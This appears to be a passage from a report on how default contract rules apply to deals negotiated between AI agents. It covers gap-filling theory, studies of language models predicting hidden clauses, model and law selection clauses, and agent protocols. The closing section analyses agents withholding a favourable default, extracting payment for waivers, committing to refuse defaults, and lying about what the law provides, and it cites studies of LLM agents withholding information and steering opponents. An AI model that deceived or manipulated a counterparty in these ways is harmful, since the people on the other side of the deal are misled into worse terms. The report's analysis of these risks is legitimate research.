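The best plan is to use fast delivery only when stock is low, for an average gain of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. A default that always requires ordinary delivery forgoes this gain. A default that always requires fast delivery yields 1.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.2, which is 2.4 less than the best plan. So a default that requires the same speed in both states yields at least 1.2 less than the best plan.

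Huang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the gap when their assumption holds, which is the probability of the least likely state times the smallest loss that any wrong action causes. Here the bound would be 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, half the actual loss of 1.2.

#### What the theorem assumes

A slightly different rule removes the loss. Under this rule, the supplier must deliver fast if the buyer asks for it and pays a surcharge of 5. The buyer will ask when fast delivery is worth 10 and won't when it is worth 1. The supplier earns 1 on each fast delivery. A court can enforce this rule without learning how much stock the buyer had.

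Huang and colleagues' theorem excludes such solutions by assuming that, under every available mechanism, there are some states in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, because even the best equilibrium in those states is worse than the best outcomes. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether the assumption is realistic.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a general form of this objection in 1999, arguing that parties who can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate may not need a contract that describes every state. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists have disputed those conditions, partly because real parties have limited reasoning ability.

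The assumption is easier to accept when the action is hidden. A surcharge can depend on whether the buyer asked for fast delivery, but not on how carefully the supplier packed the goods if nobody can check. To test such cases, the researchers had five models play versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player also chose a hidden level of effort. The contracts, written in code and enforced, could depend on cooperation but not on effort. Agents told to maximize their own payoff cooperated 82 percent of the time under these contracts, but they reached the best joint outcome in only about 40 percent of games because they put in too little effort. Agents told to maximize the group's payoff reached that outcome in almost every game.

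The researchers conclude that agents must care about each other's welfare because contracts alone are not enough. The experiment supports the claim that selfish agents exploit whatever a contract can't measure. It gives weaker support for making agents care about each other, because instructing them to maximize the group's payoff more or less tells them which outcome to choose. A principal may also not want an agent that gives up the principal's share whenever doing so would raise the group's total.

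In another of their experiments, agents that shared a fishery wrote contracts with catch limits well below the sustainable level. In rounds where an active limit was provably inefficient, the agents renegotiated it only 12.2 percent of the time. Agents may therefore keep their own clauses for too long, as people do with legal defaults.

#### What a coarse default is worth

In the delivery example, keeping the default of ordinary delivery costs a pair of agents 1.2 on average. They should replace it with the surcharge clause if writing and agreeing on that clause costs less. A lawmaker could also spare them the work by making the surcharge rule the default.

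A coarse default may still be worth having because the theorem leaves out selection failures. It compares the best possible outcome with the best equilibrium and assumes that the parties find that equilibrium. Suppose a pair loses 10 when a deal fails, as in the remedy game. A coarse default that loses 1.2 is worthwhile if it prevents failure in more than 12 percent of negotiations.

### Predicting the missing term

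A court could also avoid a coarse rule by inferring the missing term from the rest of the contract. This would be an extreme form of tailored default, with a separate term for each contract. Arbel and Hoffman tested whether readers can make such inferences by hiding a clause of a real contract and asking them what it provided, so that their answers could be checked against the original.

The study began with three contracts, one between a performer and a talent agency, one about a law firm's fee, and one for a supply of bottles. In the talent agency contract, a clause hidden from readers gave the agency its commission even if the show didn't take place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Readers saw the rest of the contract, learned that an injury had forced the performer to cancel, and chose among four answers about the commission. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77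 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models.

| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Members of the public | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Language models | 88% |
| Models, after a rewrite that reversed which side the contract favored | 60% |
| Models, given only the contract's title and the dispute | 68% |
| Models, 119 other contracts | 87% |
| Models, those of the 119 where the hidden term matched the usual default | 93.6% |
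| Models, those of the 119 where the hidden term reversed the usual default | 59.8% |

The models' success did not come simply from memorizing the contracts. Of the 119 additional contracts, 112 became public after two of the models had finished training, and those two models did as well on them as on the whole set. The models also did not rely only on standard terms. Without the text, their accuracy fell to about chance on the talent contract, though it did not fall at all on the other two original contracts. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract.

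Prediction therefore usually gives the same result as a majoritarian default. It adds most when a deal is unusual, which is also when it is least reliable. The models were right 98 percent of the time on promissory notes but only 61 percent on clauses about compensating the other side for losses. Arbel and Hoffman note that the models' score of about 60 percent on unusual terms is still higher than every human group's score. But the people answered questions only about the three original contracts, so nobody knows how lawyers would have done on the unusual ones.

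The models also sometimes predicted a term correctly in general but got its details wrong, which matters when an agent needs a specific number. The hidden clause in the bottle contract let the manufacturer charge for unused bottles at current prices, or at the cost of materials plus storage. In 84 runs, the models correctly predicted that the customer had to pay, but they got the price wrong every time. In 81 of those runs, they chose the contract price, which appeared prominently elsewhere in the document.

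#### Hidden terms and real gaps

Predicting a hidden clause differs somewhat from filling a real gap, because the rest of the contract may contain clues to what the clause said. The talent contract, for example, still stated in another section that a cancellation "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission." Parties who never thought about a question are less likely to have left such a clue. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge the difference but think the written and unwritten parts of a deal should resemble each other, because both result from the same bargain.

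James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein had already argued, as Arbel and Hoffman report, that no experiment could show whether a language model's interpretation of a contract is correct, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning." The masking design answers this objection for terms that the parties agreed on, but not where they never agreed. Arbel and Hoffman call such cases true gaps and say that their method reveals little about them. Agents that hold out for different remedies have not agreed on one, so their contract has a true gap.

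The method is even less reliable for contracts written by AI agents. Arbel and Hoffman explain that each term in a human contract is evidence about the others because people traded the terms off against each other. A model might predict a missing clause in an agent's contract just as accurately, but the prediction would reflect the agent's drafting habits and not necessarily what its principal wanted. They suggest that courts may have to look to the principal's instructions to the agent instead.

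### Whether a shared prediction could be a focal point

Two agents can coordinate by choosing the same term, whether or not it is correct. A prediction could give them that term even in a true gap, where there is no correct answer. If both know that a particular model, given their draft contract, predicts lost profits as the remedy, each has a reason to expect the other to name lost profits.

Errors that models share would hurt a court that consults several of them for independent opinions, but they would help agents, because the answers of two agents that made the same mistake would still match. Arbel and Hoffman found that the models tended to fail on the same contracts. All six missed the same five of the 119, and on two of these they all gave the same wrong answer.

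Their figures allow a rough estimate of how often two different models would agree. With an average accuracy of 87.4 percent and an average correlation of 0.54 between the models' errors, the probability that both are right is

0.874² + 0.54 × 0.874 × 0.126 ≈ 0.82.

Both are wrong about 8 percent of the time, often in the same way, so two models would predict the same term in roughly 82 to 90 percent of contracts. This is above the 60 percent threshold for giving way in the remedy game, but just below the threshold of about 91 percent that applies when the payoffs are 10 and 1.

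Agents in practice could agree less often than the models in the experiment did. The models chose among four ready-made answers, whereas agents would have to produce a term themselves. The models also had no stake in the answer. An agent might correctly predict lost profits as the remedy and still name the one its principal prefers, if it doubts that the other agent will follow the prediction.

Agents might also word the question differently. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi found that models' legal judgments are highly sensitive to the phrasing of a prompt. Arbel and Hoffman reanalyzed Choi's results for GPT-4.1 and found that rewording changed the verdict at most 3 percent of the time in two of five disputes, but between 28 and 52 percent of the time in the two least stable. Two agents that worded the question independently would agree at least 94 percent of the time in the stable disputes,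 but only 50 to 60 percent of the time in the least stable ones, where tossing separate coins would produce agreement 50 percent of the time.

#### Choice-of-model clauses

Arbel and Hoffman propose that parties deal with this problem in the contract. A choice-of-model clause would name the model that a court should consult about gaps, much as a choice-of-law clause names the state whose law applies. It could also fix the version, the prompt and the tools the model may use. Both agents could then run the same query and see the same answer.

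The parties still have to agree on the clause, and each may prefer a model that tends to favor its side. But agreeing on the clause should be easier than agreeing on the missing term itself if neither side yet knows which gaps will matter.

However, the parties can also run the model before they sign to see how it would fill each gap. Arbel and Hoffman point out that if the parties then leave a gap open, both may be content with the prediction, or one may dislike it but prefer not to raise the matter. Either way, the prediction now acts as a fallback, because each side knows what it will get if the gap stays open.

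When a contract refers to an outside standard without a date, courts often take it to include later revisions, and Arbel and Hoffman would apply the same rule to models. A model update after signing could therefore change how a gap is filled. Parties that want to keep the original version of the model would have to say so in the clause, and the developer might no longer offer that version when a dispute arises.

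#### When models disagree

A clause can name several models, but it then needs a rule for when they disagree. When Arbel and Hoffman combined their six models and required a strict majority, no answer had a majority on eight of the 119 contracts. Arbel and Hoffman recommend that a clause state how to combine the answers and what happens in a tie, and that courts examine the dispute in the ordinary way when the models diverge.

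Agents that must choose a term before signing can't wait for a later court hearing. They could agree to use the panel's majority answer, or the law's default if there is no majority. A fixed default works well as a tiebreaker because both agents can look it up and it stays the same however they word the question.

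## Who supplies the defaults for contracts made by AI agents

The law fills gaps only in contracts, so a legal default can guide two agents only if their deal binds their principals. Such deals can usually bind principals under American law, and UN model rules take the same approach. Identifying the applicable default is often harder, because statutes, a treaty, courts, arbitral bodies, marketplaces and agent protocols can all supply terms. Two agents in different countries may each look up a different rule and assume that it governs the deal.

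### When a deal between agents binds their principals

An AI agent can't be a party to a contract, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Its principal is the party, and a court may have to decide whether a deal that no human read counts as the principal's act.

In the United States, much of the answer comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted it. New York, the exception, has its own law on electronic signatures. Under the Act, electronic agents can form a contract by interacting with each other, even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The Act leaves the contract's content to other applicable law, so a gap in a sale between two agents gets the same default as a gap in a sale between two people.

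The UN Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model laws for countries to enact, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislators. Its main rules are:

- A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the actions that formed it (Article 5).
- A contract may be written in code, and its terms may draw on a changing data source, such as a published interest rate (Article 6).
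- An automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result is not enough to avoid this (Article 7).
- A party may not rely on an action of the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected (Article 8).

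Article 8 begins "Unless otherwise agreed by the parties," so it is itself a default rule. It also gives agents a legal reason to prefer ordinary terms. Suppose a supplier's agent accepts lost profits as the remedy for breach, and the law would provide the same remedy by default. The supplier could hardly call that term unexpected. A bizarre price or an extreme liability clause would be easier to challenge.

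Few countries, if any, have enacted the Model Law. An overview by UNCITRAL (2026), dated September 1, 2026, lists adoptions of eleven other model laws but has no column for this one. By comparison, more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted the commission's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. A new Commonwealth model law is meant to spread the commission's newer texts among member countries.

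Courts have mostly treated software as a tool of the firm that uses it. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* discusses a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told customers that they could claim a discount after buying a ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website. In a Singapore case, the trading platform Quoine canceled trades that a customer's program had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the customer had known of a mistake, the court asked what the programmer knew when writing the program, and it ruled against Quoine. That approach suits a program that follows fixed instructions but is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer never decided what price it would offer.

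### Whether existing law is enough

In the 2026 paper *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman argue that existing law will cope badly with agentic commerce. McCormack was then president of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers private dispute resolution, and Hoffman also co-wrote the study of gap filling by language models. According to the summary in the AAA's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they expect courts to apply doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with "costly, fragmented, and unpredictable" results. They want the firms and institutions behind agentic commerce to shape the legal infrastructure before disputes shape it.

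In the American Arbitration Association podcast *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, McCormack describes the paper's opening scenario. A manufacturer's misconfigured purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend. Their terms make the manufacturer cover claims against its suppliers, even claims that the suppliers' own conduct caused. On Monday the manufacturer accepts the goods and pays the invoices. McCormack concludes that the manufacturer has ratified most of the deals, meaning it approved them after the fact by taking the benefits.

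That conclusion is open to dispute, because ratification ordinarily requires knowledge of the important facts, and no employee had read the clause. But under the Model Law, the suppliers might not need ratification, because the agent's acts would count as the manufacturer's. The manufacturer could then avoid the clause only by showing that it was unexpected and that the suppliers should have known this.

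Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, takes the opposite view, concluding that existing doctrines are flexible enough to handle the legal status of autonomous systems, the validity of the contracts they form and the treatment of unexpected outputs. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would use the law of human agents to identify harms to avoid, then prevent them largely through software. For instance, the interface through which an agent places orders could limit what the agent can do.

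Zhai may be right that courts can decide every such case, but agents need to predict the decision before they sign. Flexible doctrines make that harder, and as of October 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, courts had yet to apply the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. But the uncertainty mostly concerns errors and authority. If two agents stay within their instructions and leave an ordinary term open, a court that accepts their contract can fill the gap as it always has.

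Lawmakers may still change who is bound by an agent's contracts. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* reported a proposal for a new type of corporate entity for AI agents. Such an entity might replace the firm behind it as the party to a contract, but someone would still have to supply any terms the contract left out.

### Possible suppliers

A default works as a focal point only if both agents can find it, both know that it applies, and neither expects it to change without notice. The possible suppliers of defaults differ in how well they meet each of these conditions.

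| Supplier | How an agent learns the rule | Whether both sides know it applies | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National sales statute | Reads the published text | Usually, if both firms are in the same state | The legislature |
| UN sales convention | Reads one treaty text and rulings from many countries | If both check that their countries belong and that the contract doesn't exclude it | The member countries |
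| Courts | Reads past judgments | Only where a court has already decided the point | Later courts or the legislature |
| Arbitral body | Reads the rules named in the contract | If the contract names them | The body itself |
| Marketplace | Reads the terms accepted on joining | Usually, since both accepted them | The operator |
| Agent protocol | Retrieves a file or message in a fixed format | If both use the same version | The protocol's maintainers |

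Statutes change slowly, which helps two agents expect the same default rule. The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) extends that advantage across borders. It governs sales between businesses in different member countries unless the businesses exclude it. UNCITRAL lists nearly 100 members, including the United States, Germany and China, but not the United Kingdom or India.

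Courts can fill gaps that no legislature foresaw, but only after a dispute. Arbitrators can fill them too, but most of their awards are confidential, so later agents don't have much to read. Private bodies are more useful to agents when they publish terms in advance. For example, the International Chamber of Commerce publishes Incoterms, three-letter codes that determine who pays for transport and when the risk of loss passes to the buyer. Two agents that both write "FOB" have agreed on a set of terms, provided they mean the same edition.

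A marketplace can give every pair of traders the same default wherever they are based, but an operator that can rewrite its terms at will is a less stable source than a legislature. FBT Gibbons' *What Epic Reveals About Agentic Commerce* identifies eight recurring provisions that allocate most of the risk in these relationships, including clauses that let one side change the terms. It finds no general American equivalent of the EU's rules protecting merchants on platforms. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* points out that one purchase can also involve separate terms from the merchant, the marketplace, the agent's own platform and the payment provider. Two agents may then know all the terms and still disagree about which set prevails.

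#### What agent protocols supply

Agent protocols are shared technical rules for how agents communicate, pay and identify themselves. Agent2Agent, for instance, lets agents from different developers find each other and exchange tasks. These protocols would be a convenient place for defaults because both agents must already follow them. However, *The Problem*, which promotes a newer standard called the Legal Context Protocol, argues that none of the more than twenty commerce protocols in use by March 2026 dealt with what happens when a transaction goes wrong.

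The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the blockchain company Integra Ledger oversee the Legal Context Protocol, a standard launched in June 2026 whose founding contributors include Google and IBM. A seller's website publishes a small file at a fixed address. The protocol's *The Standard* requires only one field in that file, a link to the seller's legal terms. Optional fields can add a fingerprint, a short code computed from the exact text of the terms. According to the AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the buyer's agent checks the terms against the fingerprint, which is then recorded with the payment so that either side can later prove which document governed the deal.

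This comes close to making the text common knowledge, but it doesn't fill gaps. The protocol leaves the terms to the parties, so if the seller's document contains no remedy for late delivery, both agents can verify that they have the same document and still have no agreed remedy. The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol* describes how the standard would complement Agent2Agent and payment protocols by adding terms, governing law and a way to resolve disputes.

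A few developers have proposed rules of their own. *ADRP* (2026), an April draft by B. Stone of SwarmSync.AI, sets out a procedure for disputes between agents in which silence counts as approval. This is a true default, and an agent could apply it without interpreting any law. But anyone can submit such a draft to the internet standards body that hosts it, and two agents should not expect each other to follow it unless both have adopted it.

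### A sale between Germany and New York

Suppose a machine maker in Germany sells equipment to a firm in New York for $1 million. Their AI agents agree on everything except the interest rate on late payments, which they leave open. German law sets the rate between businesses at nine percentage points above an official base rate, or 11 percent if the base rate is 2 percent. New York's statutory rate is 9 percent. Each agent assumes that its home rule applies, and that rule happens to favor the agent's principal.

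The buyer pays a year late. To find the rate, a lawyer would proceed in three steps:

1. **Does a treaty govern the sale?** Germany and the United States both belong to the CISG, and the contract doesn't exclude it. The treaty therefore replaces both countries' ordinary sales law on the matters it covers.
2. **Does the treaty settle the term?** Article 78 entitles the seller to interest but names no rate.
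3. **Which rule fills the gap that remains?** That depends on who decides the dispute.

A German court would apply the EU's choice-of-law rules. Under those rules, the law of the seller's country generally governs a sale of goods if the parties have chosen no law, so the German rate applies. A New York court might apply the state's rate, but a federal court in New York used the rate on US Treasury bills in *Delchi v. Rotorex* (1994), a CISG case. Arbitrators might turn to the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model contract rules that uses banks' short-term lending rate.

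| Who decides | Source of the rate | Interest for one year |
|---|---|---|
| German court | German law | $110,000 |
| New York court | New York statute | $90,000 |
| Federal court that follows *Delchi* | Treasury bills, assumed to pay 4% | $40,000 |

Each agent read its own country's law correctly but wrongly assumed that it was the place to look for the defaults. If the buyer were in London, the treaty would not apply automatically, because the United Kingdom isn't a member, and the agents would have to start with choice-of-law rules.

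Uncertainty about the default also makes the dispute harder to settle. If the seller is sure of receiving $110,000 in court and the buyer is sure of owing $90,000, they will settle only if a lawsuit would cost them at least $20,000 in total. A single known rate would let them settle even if a lawsuit would cost less than that.

### How doubt about the applicable law prevents coordination

Now suppose the agents can't leave the rate open and must name the same one, as in the remedy game. If both name the German rate, the seller gets 6 and the buyer gets 4, and if both name the New York rate, the seller gets 4 and the buyer gets 6.

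If each agent names its home rate, the two never match. This is worse than having no default, because agents without one would match 48 percent of the time in the mixed equilibrium.

Legal research helps only if it leads both agents to the same answer. Suppose each agent independently has an 80 percent chance of concluding that the German rate applies and a 20 percent chance of concluding that the New York rate applies. If each names the rate it thinks applies, they match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). With three plausible answers and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they match only 46 percent of the time. Two copies of the same model would probably agree more often, unless each started with the law of its own principal's country.

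A default has to be common knowledge, because coordination can fail even if both agents know which default applies. Suppose both know that the German rate applies, but the seller's agent doesn't know that the buyer's agent knows this. If the seller's agent thinks the buyer's agent is more than 60 percent likely to insist on the New York rate, its best choice is to name that rate too. The buyer's agent expects the seller's agent to follow German law, so it names the German rate. The two rates don't match, and the deal fails.

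### Choice-of-law clauses

Parties can remove most of this doubt by stating in the contract which country's or state's law governs it. In the German sale, a clause choosing German law would give both agents the German rate. The CISG is part of the law of every member country, so courts generally hold that a clause choosing "German law" includes the treaty. Firms that want only the domestic sales code have to exclude the treaty expressly.

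However, each principal may prefer its own law, and then the agents face another battle of the sexes over the choice-of-law clause. They still gain by bargaining over one clause instead of many terms. Suppose ten terms are open, each with the payoffs of the remedy game. If the agents settled each term separately and matched 48 percent of the time, they would match on all ten less than once in a thousand attempts. With a single clause, they need to match only once to settle all ten.

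Combining the terms under one law can also reduce the conflict. Suppose German law favors the seller on six terms and the buyer on four, making it worth 52 to the seller and 48 to the buyer, and New York law reverses those values. An agent should then accept the other side's law once it is more than 52 percent sure that the other will insist, compared with 60 percent for a single term. The benefit disappears if one law favors the same side on every term. As with a choice-of-model clause, it also shrinks if the agents can predict which gaps will matter.

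Firms often avoid a contest over whose home law applies by choosing the law of a third country. That removes the home advantage but creates another selection problem, because one agent may propose Swiss law and the other English law. Agents that can exchange messages should settle this easily if neither principal cares much which neutral law they use.

Standard forms can bring back the original uncertainty. Suppose the seller's agent sends terms that choose German law, the buyer's agent replies with terms that choose New York law, and the firms perform the contract without resolving the difference. Lawyers call this the battle of the forms. Some courts discard both clauses, while others favor the form that was sent last, so the agents would need to know which law applies before they could tell which law they had chosen.

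A machine-readable clause could let the agents detect the clash before they commit. The Legal Context Protocol has an optional field for the governing jurisdiction, with "New York, USA" as an example. An agent could compare that entry with its principal's instructions. But the entry doesn't make clear whether it includes the CISG, which is part of the law in force in New York, so the clause would need to specify that separately.

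A protocol could also supply a default choice of law for agents that name none. It might adopt the European rule and select the law of the seller's country, including the CISG wherever it applies. In the German sale, both agents would then arrive at the German rate without bargaining over the law. A protocol as such wouldn't bind national courts, so each agent would have to accept the rule as a term of the contract when it connects.

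## How agents could exploit defaults

When a legal default governs a deal, either agent may be able to exploit it against the other. An agent might stay silent about a default that favors its principal, charge the other side for waiving it, or refuse to follow a default that favors the other side. It might also falsely claim that the term it prefers is the default, and its principal might try to influence what the default is. Researchers have observed AI agents withholding information, misleading each other and steering each other toward one-sided outcomes, but not using a legal default to do so. The argument that agents would exploit defaults rests on theory and on experience with contracts between people.

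### Staying silent about a favorable default

In the earlier example with side payments, a lost-profits remedy is worth 6 to the buyer and 4 to the supplier, while a remedy limited to out-of-pocket loss is worth 4 to the buyer and 8 to the supplier. Suppose the default is lost profits and the agents have not yet signed the contract. If both know this default, they write the narrower remedy into the contract and lower the price by 2, so each gets 6.

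Now suppose only the buyer's agent knows the rule. The supplier's agent believes the law provides the narrower remedy, so it offers the same price and sees no need for a clause. The buyer's agent accepts without mentioning the rule.

| | Buyer gets | Supplier gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the default and replace it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Only the buyer's agent knows it and stays silent | 8 | 2 | 10 |

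Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner call a gap in a contract strategic when the informed party leaves it to get a larger share of the gains, even though the total is smaller. They analyzed this behavior in their 1992 article *Strategic Contractual Inefficiency and the Optimal Choice of Legal Rules*.

The supplier's agent could protect itself by always writing the remedy into the contract. Such a mistake lowers the supplier's payoff by 4, so if adding the clause lowers it by 0.1, the clause is worthwhile whenever the chance of the mistake is above 2.5 percent. Looking up the law is less reliable, since an agent can read its own country's rule correctly and still be wrong about which country's law applies.

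Parties sometimes leave a term blank without meaning to exploit the default. Ben-Shahar (2004), in *'Agreeing to Disagree'*, describes parties who know they disagree about a term and postpone the issue. Negotiation manuals recommend settling the easier points first, and each side may expect better terms later. A predictable default undermines this approach, because leaving the term blank then amounts to accepting the default, and the side it favors has little reason to return to the issue.

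Filling gaps in favor of the stronger party would also encourage silence. Ben-Shahar notes in the later essay on bargaining power that the stronger party would then leave open every issue on which it expected to lose.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, found that AI agents acting for buyers withheld private information about the buyer's type in about 47 percent of classified turns, at nearly the same rate for both types of buyer. However, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that language models did not exploit an informational advantage as fully as game theory predicts. Both studies concern facts about the parties that only one side knows, whereas either agent can look up a legal rule.

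#### Removing the reward for silence

Ben-Shahar's 2004 article proposes a default that would make silence unprofitable when the parties have deliberately left a term open. Either party could enforce the contract, but only on the reasonable terms most favorable to the other side. Suppose a landlord and a tenant agree on everything except the rent, and reasonable rents range from $3,000 to $5,000 a month. A court applying a majoritarian default might choose $4,000. Under Ben-Shahar's rule, the tenant could enforce the lease only at $5,000 and the landlord only at $3,000.

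Courts have sometimes done something similar. In *Ontario Downs v. Lauppe* (1961), the parties had agreed on the sale of 16 of the seller's 450 acres for $50,000, but not on which 16. The court let the buyer enforce the contract, but only for a parcel that the seller would choose. Other courts have let a buyer enforce a sale with open payment terms by offering the full price in cash.

This rule protects a party from a compromise it never accepted, but it gives the agents two possible contracts instead of one. Suppose the landlord would accept any rent above $2,500 and the tenant would pay up to $5,500. The party that enforces the lease gains $500 a month and the other gains $2,500. Each would rather enforce the lease than lose it, but would gain more if the other enforced it. Both may therefore wait for the other to act, as in the hawk-dove game, so a rule that deters silence can create a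 new equilibrium selection problem.

Courts could instead fill the gap against the party that drafted the contract. If the landlord drafted it, the rent would be $3,000. This works best when one side writes a standard form. When two agents have exchanged fifty versions of a contract, the record may show which agent wrote each clause but not which one is to blame for a missing clause. As Ben-Shahar notes in his essay on bargaining power, the rule against the drafter and a power-based default both depend on who could dictate the terms, but they favor opposite sides. An agent that doesn't know which approach a court will take can't predict the result.

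A duty to disclose known defaults would restore the outcome of 6 each in the example. The usual objection is that nobody would pay to learn something they then had to give away, but this matters less if an agent can look up a rule for almost nothing. The duty would create other problems. Cautious agents might send long lists of every rule that could apply, and courts would have to decide what an agent knew, perhaps from records of the documents it had retrieved.

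### Charging for release from a default

The favored side can profit even from a default that both agents understand. If the contract in the example is already binding and the default is lost profits, both sides gain if the seller pays the buyer between 2 and 4 to accept the narrower remedy. A buyer's agent that holds out for 4 captures the whole gain, and its threat to keep the default is credible because the buyer gets 6 without doing anything.

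The leverage is greater when the default fits the deal badly. In the earlier delivery example, fast delivery costs the supplier 4 but is worth only 1 to a buyer with adequate stock. If the default entitled every buyer to fast delivery, such a buyer could demand nearly 4 to waive the right. The two sides lose nothing in total if they agree on a payment, but if they fail to agree, the supplier delivers fast and together they lose 3. A human manager might not pursue such small sums, but an agent could make the same demand in thousands of contracts.

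The agents that Yao and colleagues tested responded to a price only if one side could enforce it. They would probably also respond to the bargaining power that an enforceable default gives one side, but the experiment did not let one side sell the other a release from the default.

An experiment on whether agents exploit defaults would need to distinguish leverage from ordinary bargaining, since any sensible agent compares an offer with its fallback. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) offers a usable test. It classifies an agent's private notes and counts a note as a threat only if the agent plans to use the fallback as leverage against its opponent, not if it merely mentions the fallback or prepares for it.

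The surest safeguard is a default that the parties have no reason to change. If the law had provided the narrower remedy from the start, the supplier would have had no reason to pay for a change. But lawmakers often can't find a default like that.

The duty of good faith is more flexible. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, for example, a contract may let one party set the price later, but that party must set it in good faith. Ben-Shahar describes the courts' role in such cases as policing overreaching. Courts would find it harder to apply the duty to a party that only asks for payment to give up a legal right, since parties trade rights for money all the time. A vague limit on such demands would also make the fallback less predictable for both agents.

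### Refusing the default

An agent that the default disfavors may refuse to follow it. Suppose the default in the original remedy game is lost profits, but the buyer's agent knows that the supplier's agent will name out-of-pocket loss regardless. The buyer's agent then gets nothing by following the default and 4 by also naming out-of-pocket loss. If the refusal is credible, the default loses its focal effect, because the buyer's agent no longer expects the supplier's agent to follow it.

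Before the agents meet, each principal therefore chooses whether to deploy a flexible agent, which follows the default unless it knows that the other agent will refuse, or a committed agent, which always insists on its principal's favorite equilibrium.

| Buyer's agent (rows), supplier's agent (columns) | Flexible | Committed to out-of-pocket loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | 6, 4 | 4, 6 |
| **Committed to lost profits** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

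Two flexible agents would follow the default, but it is not an equilibrium of this larger game for both principals to use flexible agents, because the supplier would gain by switching to a committed one. The default determines the remedy only if neither principal can commit its agent in advance.

Commitment benefits a supplier only if the buyer's agent recognizes it. If a flexible buyer's agent recognizes a committed supplier's agent with probability *v*, the supplier gets 6*v* on average from commitment and 4 from following the default, so commitment is better only when *v* is above two-thirds. If buyers' agents can't tell committed agents from flexible ones, they should keep naming lost profits, and committed agents will lose their deals, until more than 60 percent of suppliers' agents are committed.

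AI agents may be able to make a refusal credible more easily than people can, because a firm can publish its agent's instructions or let others inspect its code. The closest evidence comes from *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), in which language models influenced how their opponents learned in repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and steered them toward the outcomes that were best for the influencing model. Those opponents adapted during play, whereas a commercial agent may change only when its developer updates it. Even without such learning, many current agents would probably give in to a refusal they believed, as the AI sellers in Yao and colleagues' tests did when they faced a low final offer.

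The law could make refusal unprofitable by making it expensive to replace the default. *Regulating Opt-Out* calls such rules "impeding" altering rules and describes the resulting defaults as quasi-mandatory. In the remedy game, the supplier gains 2 by getting its own remedy instead of the default, so it would have no motive to refuse if opting out cost it more than 2. But in the example with side payments, replacing lost profits with the narrower remedy raises the total by only 2, so the same cost would block a change that could benefit both sides.

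### Shaping the rule

A firm that signs many similar contracts may find it cheaper to influence the default than to bargain over it each time. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 customers and each contract has the payoffs of the remedy game. Changing the default from lost profits to out-of-pocket loss would gain the supplier 2 per contract, or 200,000 in total, and cost each customer 2. The supplier could afford to lobby for the change, but no customer would spend more than 2 to oppose it. Competition might return some of the supplier's gain to customers through lower prices.

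Agents may follow such a default even if they know its origin, because a customer whose agent accepts the unfavorable remedy gets 4, compared with an average of 2.4 when the agents have no common way to choose. This makes capturing a focal point profitable. But an extremely one-sided default may stop working as a focal point, because an agent needs to be surer that the other side will insist before it accepts a more lopsided outcome.

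Parties can shape a rule without lobbying a legislature. A marketplace operator can rewrite its own terms, and a developer whose agents sign a large share of an industry's contracts could change common practice, which a majoritarian court might later copy. Trade groups can also define contract terms. *Regulating Opt-Out* gives the example of the Southern Mill Rules in the cotton trade, under which "for prompt shipment" means shipment within fourteen business days of the sale. An outsider's agent might use the phrase without knowing this.

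Defaults that depend on bargaining power also give parties a reason to invest in leverage before a negotiation, since a stronger party would get better terms in the contract's gaps as well as in the clauses it negotiates. Ben-Shahar regards much of this investment as socially wasteful because it redistributes value without creating any.

These are inferences from theory, and they concern the firms behind the agents more than the agents themselves. A rule-making body could reduce the danger by giving buyers and sellers equal votes and announcing changes well in advance. Both safeguards would slow the repair of outdated defaults, since either side could block a change it disliked and approved changes would have to wait out the notice period.

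### Passing off a private term as the default

An agent can also lie about what the law provides. Suppose the default remedy is lost profits, but the supplier's agent tells the buyer's agent that the law limits the remedy to out-of-pocket loss. If the buyer's agent believes this and names that remedy, the supplier gets 6 instead of 4.

The lie can work even if the buyer's agent doesn't believe it, because citing out-of-pocket loss as the default also indicates that the supplier's agent is likely to name that remedy. A buyer's agent that privately checks the law and names lost profits may be right about the law and still lose the deal. If it is more than 60 percent sure that the supplier's agent will name out-of-pocket loss, it should do the same. Checking helps only if the buyer's agent challenges the claim before the two agents choose, preferably with a link to the rule, so that each knows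 the other has seen it.

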